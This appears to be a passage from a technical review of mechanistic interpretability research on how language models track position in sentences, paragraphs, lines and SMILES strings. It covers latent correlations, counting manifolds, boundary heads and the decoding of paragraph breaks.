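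They ran the model on 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each. For every dense latent, they projected the residual stream at each token onto the latent's decoder vector to get *dᵢ · x*. They then correlated this number with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. They used the full stop and the newline as proxies for the start of a sentence and of a paragraph.

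The correlation was Spearman's *ρ*, which compares the order of the values rather than their sizes. Without ties, it is

*ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (n(n² − 1))*

where *n* is the number of tokens and *δ* is the difference between a token's two ranks. Suppose the four tokens after a full stop have projections of 8, 3, 2 and 1. Their distances rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and their projections rank 4, 3, 2, 1, so the squared differences add up to 20 and *ρ* is −1. An ordinary correlation would give −0.91, because the projection drops steeply at first and then levels off. Spearman's version is therefore better suited to a direction that falls steadily but not in a straight line.

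Sun and colleagues used projections instead of latent activations because Gemma 2's autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 2.5, the four values in the example might become 8, 3, 0 and 0, and the difference between the last two tokens would disappear. They suspected that the direction encodes position even where the latent is off. Their results are therefore about directions in the residual stream, and they used the autoencoder to choose which directions to test.

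They classed a latent as tracking a boundary if *ρ* was above 0.4 or below −0.4, and found three groups:

| Kind of latent | Distance from | Layers | Example in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-tracking | last full stop | mainly before layer 10 | 4341 |
| Paragraph-tracking | last newline | mainly before layer 10 | 8680 |
| Context-tracking | start of the input | throughout | 697 |

Context-tracking latents resemble the position neurons in GPT-2. Sun and colleagues knew of no earlier reports of the other two kinds, which track position in a sentence or paragraph. Latent 4341 has high projections at the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences, and latent 8680 has high projections at the beginnings of paragraphs.

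The cut-off of 0.4 is lenient, and a latent can pass it without being a counter. If all sentences were the same length, a direction that separated the first half of each sentence from the second, but varied at random within each half, would score −0.75. The correlations therefore show that the model's activations distinguish early positions from late ones, but not how finely. The labels are also rough, because they count the full stop in "Dr." as the end of a sentence and miss sentences that end in a question mark. Such errors would usually weaken the correlation for a direction that follows real sentences.

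Restricting the study to dense latents also excludes some candidates. In text with 20-token sentences, a latent active only on the first token of each sentence would be active on 5% of tokens, too few to be included. Sun and colleagues expected latents that track position to be dense because position is relevant to every prediction. How likely a full stop is always depends on how far into the sentence the text has got, so it makes sense for a model to represent position in the same direction at every token.

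The correlations don't show how Gemma 2 computes these distances. Unlike GPT-2, the model has no position vectors and instead adjusts attention according to the distance between tokens. An attention head could track the distance from the last full stop by spreading its weight evenly over that full stop and every token since. The full stop would get half the weight at the next token, a third at the one after, and so on, so the head would copy less information from it as the sentence went on. A model can learn something similar for the whole input. Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model without position vectors, and it still developed neurons that separated early positions from late ones.

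### One direction, two latents

Dense latents usually come in pairs with nearly opposite vectors, which Sun and colleagues call antipodal pairs. This is probably because a latent's activation can't be negative. Suppose the model's activation along a direction *d* falls from +2 at the start of a sentence to −2 at the end. A latent with decoder vector *d* can reconstruct the positive values, but it would need an activation of −2 to reconstruct the end. A second latent with decoder vector −*d* can reconstruct the negative values, with an activation of +2 at the end.

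To measure how common this is, Sun and colleagues gave each latent *i* the score

*sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) ]*

where *e* and *d* are the encoder and decoder vectors, and the cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A partner with both cosines at −0.95 gives a score of 0.90. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score highly, but a separate check found that scores close to 1 came only from opposites. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The association between density and pairing also appeared in an autoencoder for GPT-2 and in autoencoders of the TopK type, so it isn't peculiar to one model or design.

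Two latents in a dictionary, one labelled "beginning of sentence" and the other "end of sentence", may be the two halves of one feature, so a count of structural latents would include that feature twice. Pairing also helps explain why these latents are dense. If the feature has a value at every token and two latents divide those tokens between them, each could be active about half the time.

### Does the density come from the model or the autoencoder?

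An autoencoder might produce dense latents simply because a few always-active latents make reconstruction easier, whatever the activations contain. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the directions behind the dense latents and training a new autoencoder on what was left. The steps were:

1. Train a TopK autoencoder on a billion tokens' worth of activations from layer 25, the model's last.
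2. Take the subspace spanned by the decoder vectors of its dense latents, meaning every direction that combinations of those vectors can produce.
3. Replace each activation *x* with *x − Px*, where *Px* is the part of *x* that lies in this subspace.
4. Train a new autoencoder on the altered activations and count its dense latents.

The new autoencoder learned virtually no dense latents, which suggests that the density does not come from training. A comparison autoencoder, trained after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, still had many dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents either, since their number stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

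This is good evidence that the density at layer 25 reflects the model's activations. It is less direct evidence about the latents that track position in sentences and paragraphs, because those are mainly found before layer 10. Layer 25 has a different set of dense latents, a fifth of which raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues also found that layers 0 to 4 largely share one dense subspace, while layers 10 to 22 share another. Repeating the experiment at layer 5 would test the sentence and paragraph latents themselves.

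Even if these results were replicated, they would not show that the model uses the position latents. For some other dense latents, including a group that binds to the topics of a passage, Sun and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effect on the output. For position latents, they provide correlations and examples. A direct test would push the activations along latent 4341's direction in the middle of a sentence and check whether a full stop became more or less likely.

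### Newlines that don't start paragraphs

Sun and colleagues used newlines to find paragraph latents, so the latents might only be tracking newlines. To check, they added formatting newlines to a passage and looked at latent 8680 again. Its projections still marked the beginnings of the original paragraphs and did not restart at the added newlines. The researchers conclude that the direction tracks true paragraph breaks, and that distance from the last newline is only a proxy for position in the paragraph.

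This is the most interesting result for structural encoding because the representation stayed the same when the surface cue changed. But it is an illustration, not a measurement over a corpus, and simpler explanations could fit. The feature might respond only to newlines after a full stop, and so not to one inserted mid-sentence, or it might respond to a change of subject, and so not to a newline inserted between two sentences on the same topic. A larger test could insert newlines in both places, and also delete real paragraph breaks to see whether the projection still rises where the new paragraph would have begun.

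Separating paragraph position from sentence position is harder. Latents that correlate strongly with distance from the last full stop also tend to correlate with distance from the last newline, because the two kinds of boundary often coincide. In the first sentence of a paragraph, the two distances are practically the same. If every paragraph in a document had two sentences of equal length, a direction that perfectly tracked only position in the sentence would still have a correlation of about 0.5 with distance from the last newline, and would pass the 0.4 cut-off for both categories. With three sentences per paragraph, the correlation falls to about 0.33, so the overlap depends on the kind of text. A partial correlation, which adjusts for one distance while measuring the other, could reduce the confusion.

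In their overview of the layers, Sun and colleagues assigned latents that met both criteria to the sentence group, so the overview probably shows too few paragraph latents. Some latents may be mixtures of sentence and paragraph features. Training does little to separate two dense features in an autoencoder, because both are active so often that a blend of them can reconstruct the activations just as well. Latent 4341 responds strongly to topic sentences, which often open a paragraph, and this would fit such a blend.

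Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy collections of sparse features. Their interpretations come mainly from one model, with a single dictionary size and sparsity setting at each layer. Larger models could differ, as larger OPT models did in how explicitly they encoded absolute position. The OPT result is only a partial guide, though, because distance from a sentence boundary is useful in a document of any length.

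### Position and branches in a chemical language model

Similar latents also appear in MolFormer, a model that was never trained on prose. It learns from molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a line of text. Acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`, where `C` is a carbon atom, `O` is an oxygen atom and `=` is a double bond. Parentheses enclose a branch off the main chain, and digits mark where rings close. SMILES has no sentences or paragraphs, but it has nesting, much like the brackets in the Linux code.

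In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 3,072 latents at five of MolFormer's layers. They correlated each latent's activation with the token's position in the string, averaged the correlations across molecules, and called a latent positional if the average was at least 0.6 in absolute value. Positional latents were common in the early layers and became rarer towards the final ones, roughly as sentence and paragraph latents do in Gemma 2.

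Many of these latents combine position with a type of token. One in layer 1 is active on carbon atoms outside aromatic rings and strengthens towards the end of the string. One in layer 6 is active on closing parentheses and weakens towards the end. A latent in layer 9 is more like a structural feature, because its activation falls from the opening parenthesis to the closing one in the branch `(=O)`. Kenneth and colleagues interpret this as tracking whether the branch is complete, though they also describe it more cautiously as "possibly tracking double-bonded oxygens". A latent that simply responded to each of those few tokens with a different strength would produce the same pattern. Longer branches with other contents would better test whether it tracks branches in general.

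MolFormer also differs from Gemma 2 in being an encoder, so each token's vector can draw on the whole string, including later tokens. In Gemma 2, a token's vector can contain the distance from the start of the sentence but only an estimate of the distance to its end. A MolFormer latent that weakens towards the end of a string could therefore track either distance, and a rank correlation within each string can't distinguish the two.

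Unlike the position latents in Gemma 2, those in the chemical study were tested causally. The same molecule can have several SMILES strings, depending on which atom comes first. Ethanol, for example, can be written as `CCO` or `OCC`. MolFormer's training data used one standard form, and rewriting a molecule in another form changed many latents, with position latents prominent among them in the early layers. Kenneth and colleagues took 21,545 pairs of standard and non-standard strings with equal numbers of tokens, patched the position latents' activations from the standard string into the run on the non-standard one, and counted how many other latents still differed strongly between the two.

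Patching layer 1 alone sharply increased the number of strongly shifted latents at layer 3. Patching layers 1 and 3 together greatly reduced the number of shifted non-position latents in layers 9 and 12, and adding layer 6 left only one in layer 9 and none in layer 12. The early position latents evidently influence what later layers represent. But because many of them are active only on certain atoms, the patch also carries over information about which atoms are where. Patching an equal number of early latents that respond to atoms but not to position would help show how much of the reduction is due to position itself.

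## How a model counts characters and decides to break a line

The correlations in Gemma 2 don't show how the model computes its position in a sentence or paragraph, or whether it uses the result. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) answers much of both questions for position in a line. It examines how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, as in old emails, scanned articles and court rulings.

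A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, and the input doesn't include the number of characters in each token or the width of the page. To end a line in the right place, the model needs the number of characters since the last newline, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word.

### The aluminum prompt

The study's main example is a sentence about choosing a metal, wrapped to an intended width of 50 characters. The first line, "After gallium was ruled out due to melting point,", has 49 characters, and the second has 47. The third stops after 42, at "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the correct next token is a newline. In an archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) print a companion prompt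 in which the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits.

The model has to infer the line width. On the first line, "point," fit but "the" did not, so the limit is between 49 and 52 characters. If it is 52, "aluminum." would just fit, so the line break is not quite certain. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

For an overview of the computation, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly latents affect one another and the output on a single prompt. The latents came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of ten million entries. The graph suggested this sequence:

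1. Latents at a newline represent the width of the line that it ends, and latents at later tokens represent the number of characters so far in the current line.
2. Together, these activate latents for the number of characters remaining.
3. The latents for characters remaining combine with others for the expected word, "aluminum", to activate a latent that favours a newline.

To check this beyond one prompt, the researchers made text in which they knew every count. They removed all the newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters, always breaking at the last word boundary that fit. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

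Removing the newlines also removes the paragraph breaks, so a newline in this text means only that the line was full. The experiments therefore concern only layout, unlike the test of paragraph position in Gemma 2.

### Ten latents and one curve

The researchers plotted each latent's average activation against the character count and found ten latents with smooth tuning curves. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so most positions have two active latents. At "called", the active latents covered roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. The ranges are wider later in the line. Dictionaries of other sizes produced very similar ranges, so they are less likely to be an accident of one dictionary.

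A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an *R²* of 0.985. This might suggest that the count lies along a single direction and simply grows, but other arrangements can score just as well. Consider a helix that turns once every 100 characters while rising steadily:

*h(c) = (cos(2πc/100), sin(2πc/100), c/100)*

Counts of 0, 25, 50 and 75 are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0.25), (−1, 0, 0.5) and (0, −1, 0.75). A probe with weights (0, 0, 100) predicts every count exactly using only the third coordinate. But the points differ mostly in the other two coordinates, and later layers could be using those instead.

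To find the shape of the model's character-count representation, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors of all tokens at each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. In those six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three.

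The paper calls such a curve a feature manifold, a continuous shape whose points correspond to the values of a feature. The ten latents serve as landmarks along it. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from those latents alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the landmarks.

The 95% figure describes averages over tokens with the same count, so it doesn't show how precise the count is at any one token. Probes trained to choose among the 150 possible counts were typically off by about five characters, so the representation is fairly noisy.

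### Why a curve works better than a line

If a model represented character counts as equal steps along a straight line, the vector for 150 characters would be 150 times as long as the vector for one. Transformers rescale their activations, which would then make large counts hard to tell apart. Giving each count its own direction would avoid this problem but use 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise that gives neighbouring counts similar vectors and distant counts different ones.

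This compromise leaves a visible trace called ringing. A simplified version of the paper's explanation puts the 150 counts around a circle, at 2.4° per character, and gives the count at angle *θ* the vector

*v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5*

The similarity between two counts whose angles differ by *Δ* is then

*v(θ) · v(θ + Δ) = (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5*

This similarity is 1 for identical counts and 0 for counts that are 30 characters apart. It falls to −0.25 at a distance of about 44 and rises again to 0.2 at 75. Haiku's vectors also become dissimilar with distance and then slightly similar again. The same pattern appeared when the researchers simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with attraction between near neighbours and repulsion between all others. Ringing therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to language.

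### Does the model use the curve?

In the first test, the researchers ablated the subspace that contains the curve at one early layer and compared the effect with that of ablating a random subspace of the same size. Ablating the curve's subspace made predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere.

They then patched the end of the aluminum prompt to change its apparent count from 42 to some other number *c*:

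*x ← x − μ₄₂ + μ_c*

where *μ_c* is the average activation of tokens with count *c*. They did this at three neighbouring early layers, for the last two tokens. The patch changed whether Haiku broke the line, and changing only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough. This is much stronger evidence than the probe score, because the text stayed the same while the represented count changed.

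### How the first two layers build the count

Each token's starting vector already reflects the token's length. The average vectors for tokens of each length, from 1 to 14 characters, form a roughly circular pattern. Attention heads then combine the token lengths along the line into a character count. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affected this count four times as much as the feed-forward networks did, so they concentrated on the heads in layers 0 and 1.

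For the first *s* tokens of a line, a typical counting head in layer 0 puts all its attention on the previous newline. It then spreads its attention over up to *r* recent tokens, until the newline gets none. An average token has about four characters, so the head's output favours a count of about 4*s* while the newline has all the attention and about 4(*s* + *r*) once it has none. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

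One of these heads attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. With *s* = 4 and *r* = 8, such a head would favour counts near 16 at the start of a line and near 48 once the newline was out of range. This estimate is very coarse, and the outputs of any one head in layer 0 lie almost on a straight line. But different heads stop attending to the newline at different points, so their outputs add up to a curve.

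Five heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an *R²* of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 combine token lengths with the estimate from layer 0. Together, eleven heads from the two layers reach an *R²* of 0.97.

Haiku seems to measure line width in a similar way, by counting the characters between one newline and the next. At the newline that ends each line, another family of latents represents the different possible widths. How the model combines the widths of several earlier lines is still unknown. It might use the longest, or a running average that gives recent lines more weight.

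### How boundary heads compare the count with the width

At "called", the model has to compare a count of 42 with a width stored at an earlier newline. An attention head can make the comparison because its attention to an earlier token depends on a dot product:

*score = (Qx) · (Kz)*

Here *x* is the vector at the current token, *z* is the vector at the newline, and *Q* and *K* are the head's learned matrices.

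With a curve, the matrices can rotate one set of vectors relative to the other. In the circle model, moving every count forward by 19.2° is the same as adding eight characters, so a count of 42 matches a width of 50, and 92 matches 100. The score therefore peaks eight characters before the limit, whatever the limit is. If the count and the width were instead plain numbers along one direction, the score would be proportional to their product. For a width of 50, the product rises from 2,100 at a count of 42 to 3,000 at a count of 60, so the score would have no peak near the limit.

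Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that work this way and called them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the vectors for a character count and an equal line width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of about 0.25. After one boundary head's matrices transform the vectors, each count aligns most closely with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produce almost no alignment.

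A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space. One gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, probably because its response rises and then falls as the limit approaches. Haiku uses sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets. In one set, the first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. The sum of the three outputs traces an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions, so every distance in the range has a distinct value.

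The researchers repeated the ablation and patching on this two-dimensional representation. As before, ablating it had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. Patching in other values at the end of the aluminum prompt changed the newline prediction, even though the text still had the same number of characters.

### Will the next word fit?

The latents that detect an approaching line end appear about a third of the way through the model and don't depend on the next word. Later latents depend on the length of the likely next word. Break predictors are active only if it is too long to fit on the line, while break suppressors are active if it barely fits.

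In the aluminum graph, the most influential latent was a break predictor, which raised the probability of a newline and lowered that of "aluminum". Its two main inputs were a latent that promotes "aluminum" and a latent for the approaching boundary, so the model represents the word it is about to postpone.

Near the end of the model, the vectors for characters remaining and for the length of the next token vary along directions at right angles. Suppose each varies along one direction of length 1, *a* for the *i* characters remaining and *b* for the *j* characters needed. The activation is then

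*x = i a + j b*

and a weight vector *w = b − a* gives *w · x = j − i*. For "aluminum." the result is 10 − 8 = 2, so the line should break. For "tin." it is 5 − 8 = −3, so the word fits. If both quantities used the same direction, the activation would contain only their sum, and the model could not distinguish eight left and ten needed from the reverse.

A flat boundary fitted to Haiku's average vectors separated real tokens followed by newlines from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen token followed by a newline scores higher than a randomly chosen token that isn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Some errors come from using only three dimensions, and others from Haiku's mistakes about the next word.

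The explanation of this last step is the least complete. A fully general mechanism would move the probability of every word too long to fit on the line to the newline and leave the relative probabilities of the other words unchanged. But Haiku's predictions at line ends differed considerably from its predictions for the same text without newlines. The study also doesn't explain how the model handles words made of several tokens.

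Other latents help predict what follows the break. If a line stops eight characters short of the limit, the next word must have at least eight characters, or it would have fitted. Haiku has latents that activate on newlines and represent this unused space, although a quick look at their examples would suggest they respond to newlines in general. It also has latents for the row and column of a separator in a Markdown table. In larger tables, the representations of the row and column numbers form curves with the same ringing as the character count.

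### Inserted strings that disrupt the count

Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous newline. Gurnee and colleagues found that in other kinds of text these heads sometimes attend instead to `@@`, a delimiter in git diffs, which list changes to files. A diff can place `@@` markers and line numbers before code on the same line, so the marker can be a better starting point for the count than the newline.

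The researchers then inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt, where it had no such function, without changing the line length. The insertion made the relevant heads split their attention between the previous newline and the `@@`, and it disrupted Haiku's newline prediction.

To see how specific this effect was, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Half the strings repeated one character, which made no clear difference. Most strings had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the newline prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as `>>`, `}}`, `||` and a double backtick. The strings that most changed the heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction most.

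Inserting `@@` could also change Haiku's answer when researchers asked it to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, whichever option came first. If the text after the `@@` was still longer than the alternative, Haiku picked the alternative as the shorter one. This is consistent with Haiku measuring length from the marker.

These results make it harder to separate structural encodings from surface cues. The character count adapts to any of the tested line widths, and changing the count changes the line break, so it is much more than a response to particular tokens. But where the count starts depends on cues learned in training, and those cues can be misleading in unfamiliar text. A representation can therefore follow the structure of ordinary documents and still fail when a misleading cue affects one of its inputs.

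However, the connection with attention is a correlation across strings. A stray `}}` might also suggest that the document is code, where line lengths follow different rules. Restoring the heads' original attention while leaving the inserted string in place would show how much of the disruption the change in attention causes.

### Open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's activations, but T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on models anyone can download. It used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Because tokenizers differ, it counted any predicted token that contained a newline as a line break.

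GPT-2-XL predicted only 19.7% of the line breaks, against 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data, since size doesn't explain it. That is plausible, but the two model families also differ in other ways, including their tokenizers. The measure covers only places where a line should end, so it does not penalise newlines predicted too early.

At each layer, a linear probe predicted the number of characters since the last newline. The table gives the best layer for each model:

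| Model | Line breaks predicted | Peak probe *R²* | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 0.791 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (family range) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family range) | 0.363 | 6 |

The probe score is a poor guide to how many line breaks a model predicts. Pythia-160m scores slightly higher than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer line breaks, so the smaller model's difficulty may be in comparing the count with the line width. Gemma 3 4B scores low but, like every model in its family, predicts most line breaks. It may represent the count in a form that a linear probe captures less well.

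The best layers are also later than in Haiku, where the count was highly accurate after layer 1. None of the open models peaked in its first two layers, and the median best layer was layer 6. Layer numbers are only roughly comparable across models of different depths, but these results suggest that a study of the first two layers alone would miss much of the counting in open models.

T-Tech also searched public sparse autoencoders for latents whose average activation varied strongly with position. Many had hill-shaped tuning curves like those in Haiku. One latent in Llama peaks around character 62, and one in Gemma 2 peaks around character 69. The peaks of the top 20 latents in each model cover almost the whole line. The automatic labels for these latents often sounded plausible but didn't mention their role in tracking position. Anthropic's researchers had a similar problem reading examples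 themselves. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on the rewrapped text.

These experiments are correlational. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence for an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They measured error as the distance in characters between the model's first predicted newline and the correct position. Removing three directions at layer 5, found by PCA on the average vectors, raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters in text wrapped at 150 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect.

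The effect depended heavily on which directions were removed. Todd and colleagues also fitted probes for the three coordinates of a helix. These probes tracked the count well, but removing their directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. The probes had picked up information about the count, but apparently not the copy the model mainly relied on.

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama so that its activations at layer 5 followed an ideal helix, without training it directly on newlines. This reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters across line widths of up to 300 characters. Copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only slightly, to 12.9 characters, so training on the helix must also have changed other parts of the representation that help with line breaks.

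### Does the curve repeat every 155 characters?

T-Tech measured how quickly the curve turns. It plotted the average vectors on their first two principal components, calculated each one's angle *θ*, and fitted a straight line:

*θ(c) = ωc + b,  T = 2π/|ω|*

*T*, the number of characters in a full turn, was 154.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 154.2 for Qwen3 8B and 155.1 for Gemma 2 9B. These separately trained models may agree because all the text had lines of 150 characters, rather than because they share a natural unit of length. T-Tech notes that *T* is close to the line length.

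The method could easily produce a period of about 150. PCA finds the directions along which the points vary most, and a smooth curve projected onto the first two often forms roughly one loop over the whole range. When it does, and the range ends at 150, the fitted period will be near 150.

Todd and colleagues obtained almost the same value for Llama, 154.77, but they fitted it over the same range, so the match is not independent support. If the curve repeated every 155 characters, a count of 200 would have the same angle as a count of 45. But when they extended the range to 300 characters, they saw no second turn in the three dimensions they examined, and the share of variance that the ideal helix explained fell from 0.69 to 0.18.

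The period therefore probably reflects the range of the data more than a repeating code in the models. A second turn could still exist in other dimensions, and the directions came from lines of at most 150 characters. Fitting the curve separately on text wrapped at 80, 150 and 250 characters would settle the question, because a period that changed with the width would be a product of the wrapping.

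### The same comparison in other tasks

A target length can also be a number of words. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given number of words. They found three attention heads in layer 18 whose outputs depend on how much of the sentence remains. One responds most strongly fairly early, one from the middle, and one just before the end, so their ranges overlap much like those of Haiku's boundary heads.

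The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. In one experiment, each prompt contained random strings of equal length between backticks. The researchers took the activations at the closing backticks of strings with 10 to 24 characters and patched them into a prompt whose strings had 30, 40 or 50. Llama then usually predicted that the next string would end near the shorter length. A closing backtick can thus store the length of the string before it, as a newline does for a line in Haiku. This may help explain why delimiters were among the strings that disrupted Haiku's count.

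In these heads, the vectors for the current position and the target length lie on aligned curves, again with ringing. Dunefsky and colleagues found signs that the heads are also active near the ends of DNA sequences, tweets quoted in news articles and the cells of text tables. Two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study, so the confirmation is not fully independent, but the model is from a different company and its weights are public.

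### How the curve forms during training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari tracked how such a curve develops as a small transformer learns to predict line breaks in synthetic text with one fixed line width. The counting curve emerged fairly suddenly, at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

Early in training, ablating the counting subspace had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, the same ablation increasingly damaged the line-break predictions. This links the curve to the new ability more closely than timing alone would.

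Chaudhari describes the transition as an escape from a saddle point, a region where the loss is nearly flat but slopes downwards in at least one direction. Training slows there until it moves in that direction. The changes to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards along one direction, both of which support this description. Starting with smaller weights delayed the transition.

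Because every document had the same line width, this model could learn the limit once and, unlike Haiku, did not have to infer it from earlier lines. The experiment therefore shows how a character count can form, but not how boundary heads develop.

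## What models predict and store at paragraph breaks and punctuation

In hard-wrapped text, the position of a newline depends on the lengths of words and lines, whereas a paragraph break depends more on what the text says and usually has more than one reasonable place. Some researchers have studied paragraph breaks by checking where a model would put them. Others have tried to decode what a model's activations contain when it reaches one.

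### Inserting paragraph breaks

Retkowski and Waibel gave Llama models transcripts of TED talks without their paragraph breaks and forced a yes-or-no choice at the end of each sentence. The rule compares Llama's merged token with a bare full stop, and starts a new paragraph if

*P(full stop + double newline) > P(full stop)*

given the transcript and the paragraphs formatted so far. If several tokens could end both the sentence and the paragraph, the rule uses the most probable one. It ignores every other token, which stops the model from rewriting the talk. Without this restriction, Llama 3.1 70B copied only 64% of the transcripts exactly, even ignoring paragraph breaks.

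The main score is F1. It combines precision *p*, the share of predicted breaks that match the original, with recall *r*, the share of original breaks that the model finds:

*F1 = 2pr / (p + r)*

The table gives results for 520 talks, with scores out of 100:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random breaks, using the true number of them | 17.1 |
| A break after every five sentences | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 |
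| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a rule for audience reactions | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on TED talks | 68.4 |
| MiniSeg, a much smaller model trained for segmentation | 72.7 |

The original transcripts put audience reactions such as "(Laughter)" in their own paragraphs, but Llama left them in the surrounding text. Adding these breaks afterwards with a simple rule closes nearly half the gap between the 8-billion-parameter model and its fine-tuned version. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning could therefore come from learning a formatting convention for a few fixed strings.

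Paragraph breaks that differ from the original ones can also be acceptable. Four people rated paragraphs on a scale from 1 to 5. Paragraphs divided by Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.64, those in the original transcripts 3.50, and those made by breaking after every five sentences 3.30. With only about 24 ratings for each method, these differences could be due to chance.

Good segmentation shows that a model has useful information about paragraphs, but it doesn't locate a feature inside the model. According to the formula for next-token probabilities, with *x* as the final vector,

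*log [P(break) / P(stop)] = (u_break − u_stop) · x*

The rule therefore inserts a break exactly when *x* has a positive dot product with the direction *u_break − u_stop*. The output layer supplies such a direction for any two tokens, including "freezer" and "boats", so its existence doesn't show that the model has a paragraph feature. The same output could result from an earlier layer counting the sentences since the last break, detecting a change of vocabulary, or detecting that the next sentence starts with "So".

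The prompt contains the whole transcript, so at the end of one sentence an attention head can look up the next. The prompt also includes instructions to look for changes of topic, transitional phrases and overlong paragraphs. A model writing a new text has no next sentence to look up, so this task provides little evidence of how it places breaks in its own writing.

An earlier experiment showed how much a model's predictions at a break can depend on the token that marks it. In *Semantics of the Unwritten*, Bai, Shi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 on short stories in which every paragraph ended with either a newline or a new special token. They measured how well each version predicted the end of the story using perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability of the correct token. The perplexity was 2.26 with the new token, or a probability of about 0.44, and about 20,500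 with the newline. When newlines appeared only between paragraphs, so that the last paragraph had none after it, the perplexity was 4.32.

Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 tends not to end a text after a newline, even after fine-tuning. The new token had the same function in the stories as the newline, so the difference between them probably comes from what GPT-2 had learned about newlines before fine-tuning. The models also ranked the end-of-text token higher at the ends of later paragraphs. This could reflect the story or just the position number that GPT-2 receives with each token.

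### Decoding the next paragraph

*PARASCOPES* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the activations at a double newline contain information about the paragraph that follows. The main model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote about a million texts from prompts that gave a type of text, a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length. The texts contained about ten million paragraphs, defined as stretches of text between double newlines. The researchers decoded the activations in two ways.

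The continuation decoder needs no training. It runs a second copy of the model on a prompt containing only a start marker and a double newline. At every layer, it replaces the activation at this double newline with the one saved from the original text. The model then generates up to 128 tokens. These tokens can attend to the double newline and to one another, but not to the original prompt or the earlier paragraphs, so any resemblance to the real next paragraph must depend on information stored at that one token.

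The linear decoder uses SONAR, an autoencoder for text. SONAR's encoder turns a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder turns that vector back into text. The researchers trained a linear map

*ẑ = Wr + b*

where *r* holds the rescaled outputs of the attention and feed-forward networks in the last 12 layers at the double newline. The target is the SONAR vector of the real next paragraph. After training on 100,000 examples, the map predicts a vector for a new text, and SONAR's decoder writes it out as a paragraph.

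To score the results, a separate embedding model turned the decoded and real paragraphs into vectors, and the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between them:

| Source of the text | Mean similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.20 |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 |
| Empty context plus the first five real tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear decoder | 0.55 |
| Regeneration from the full context | 0.82 |
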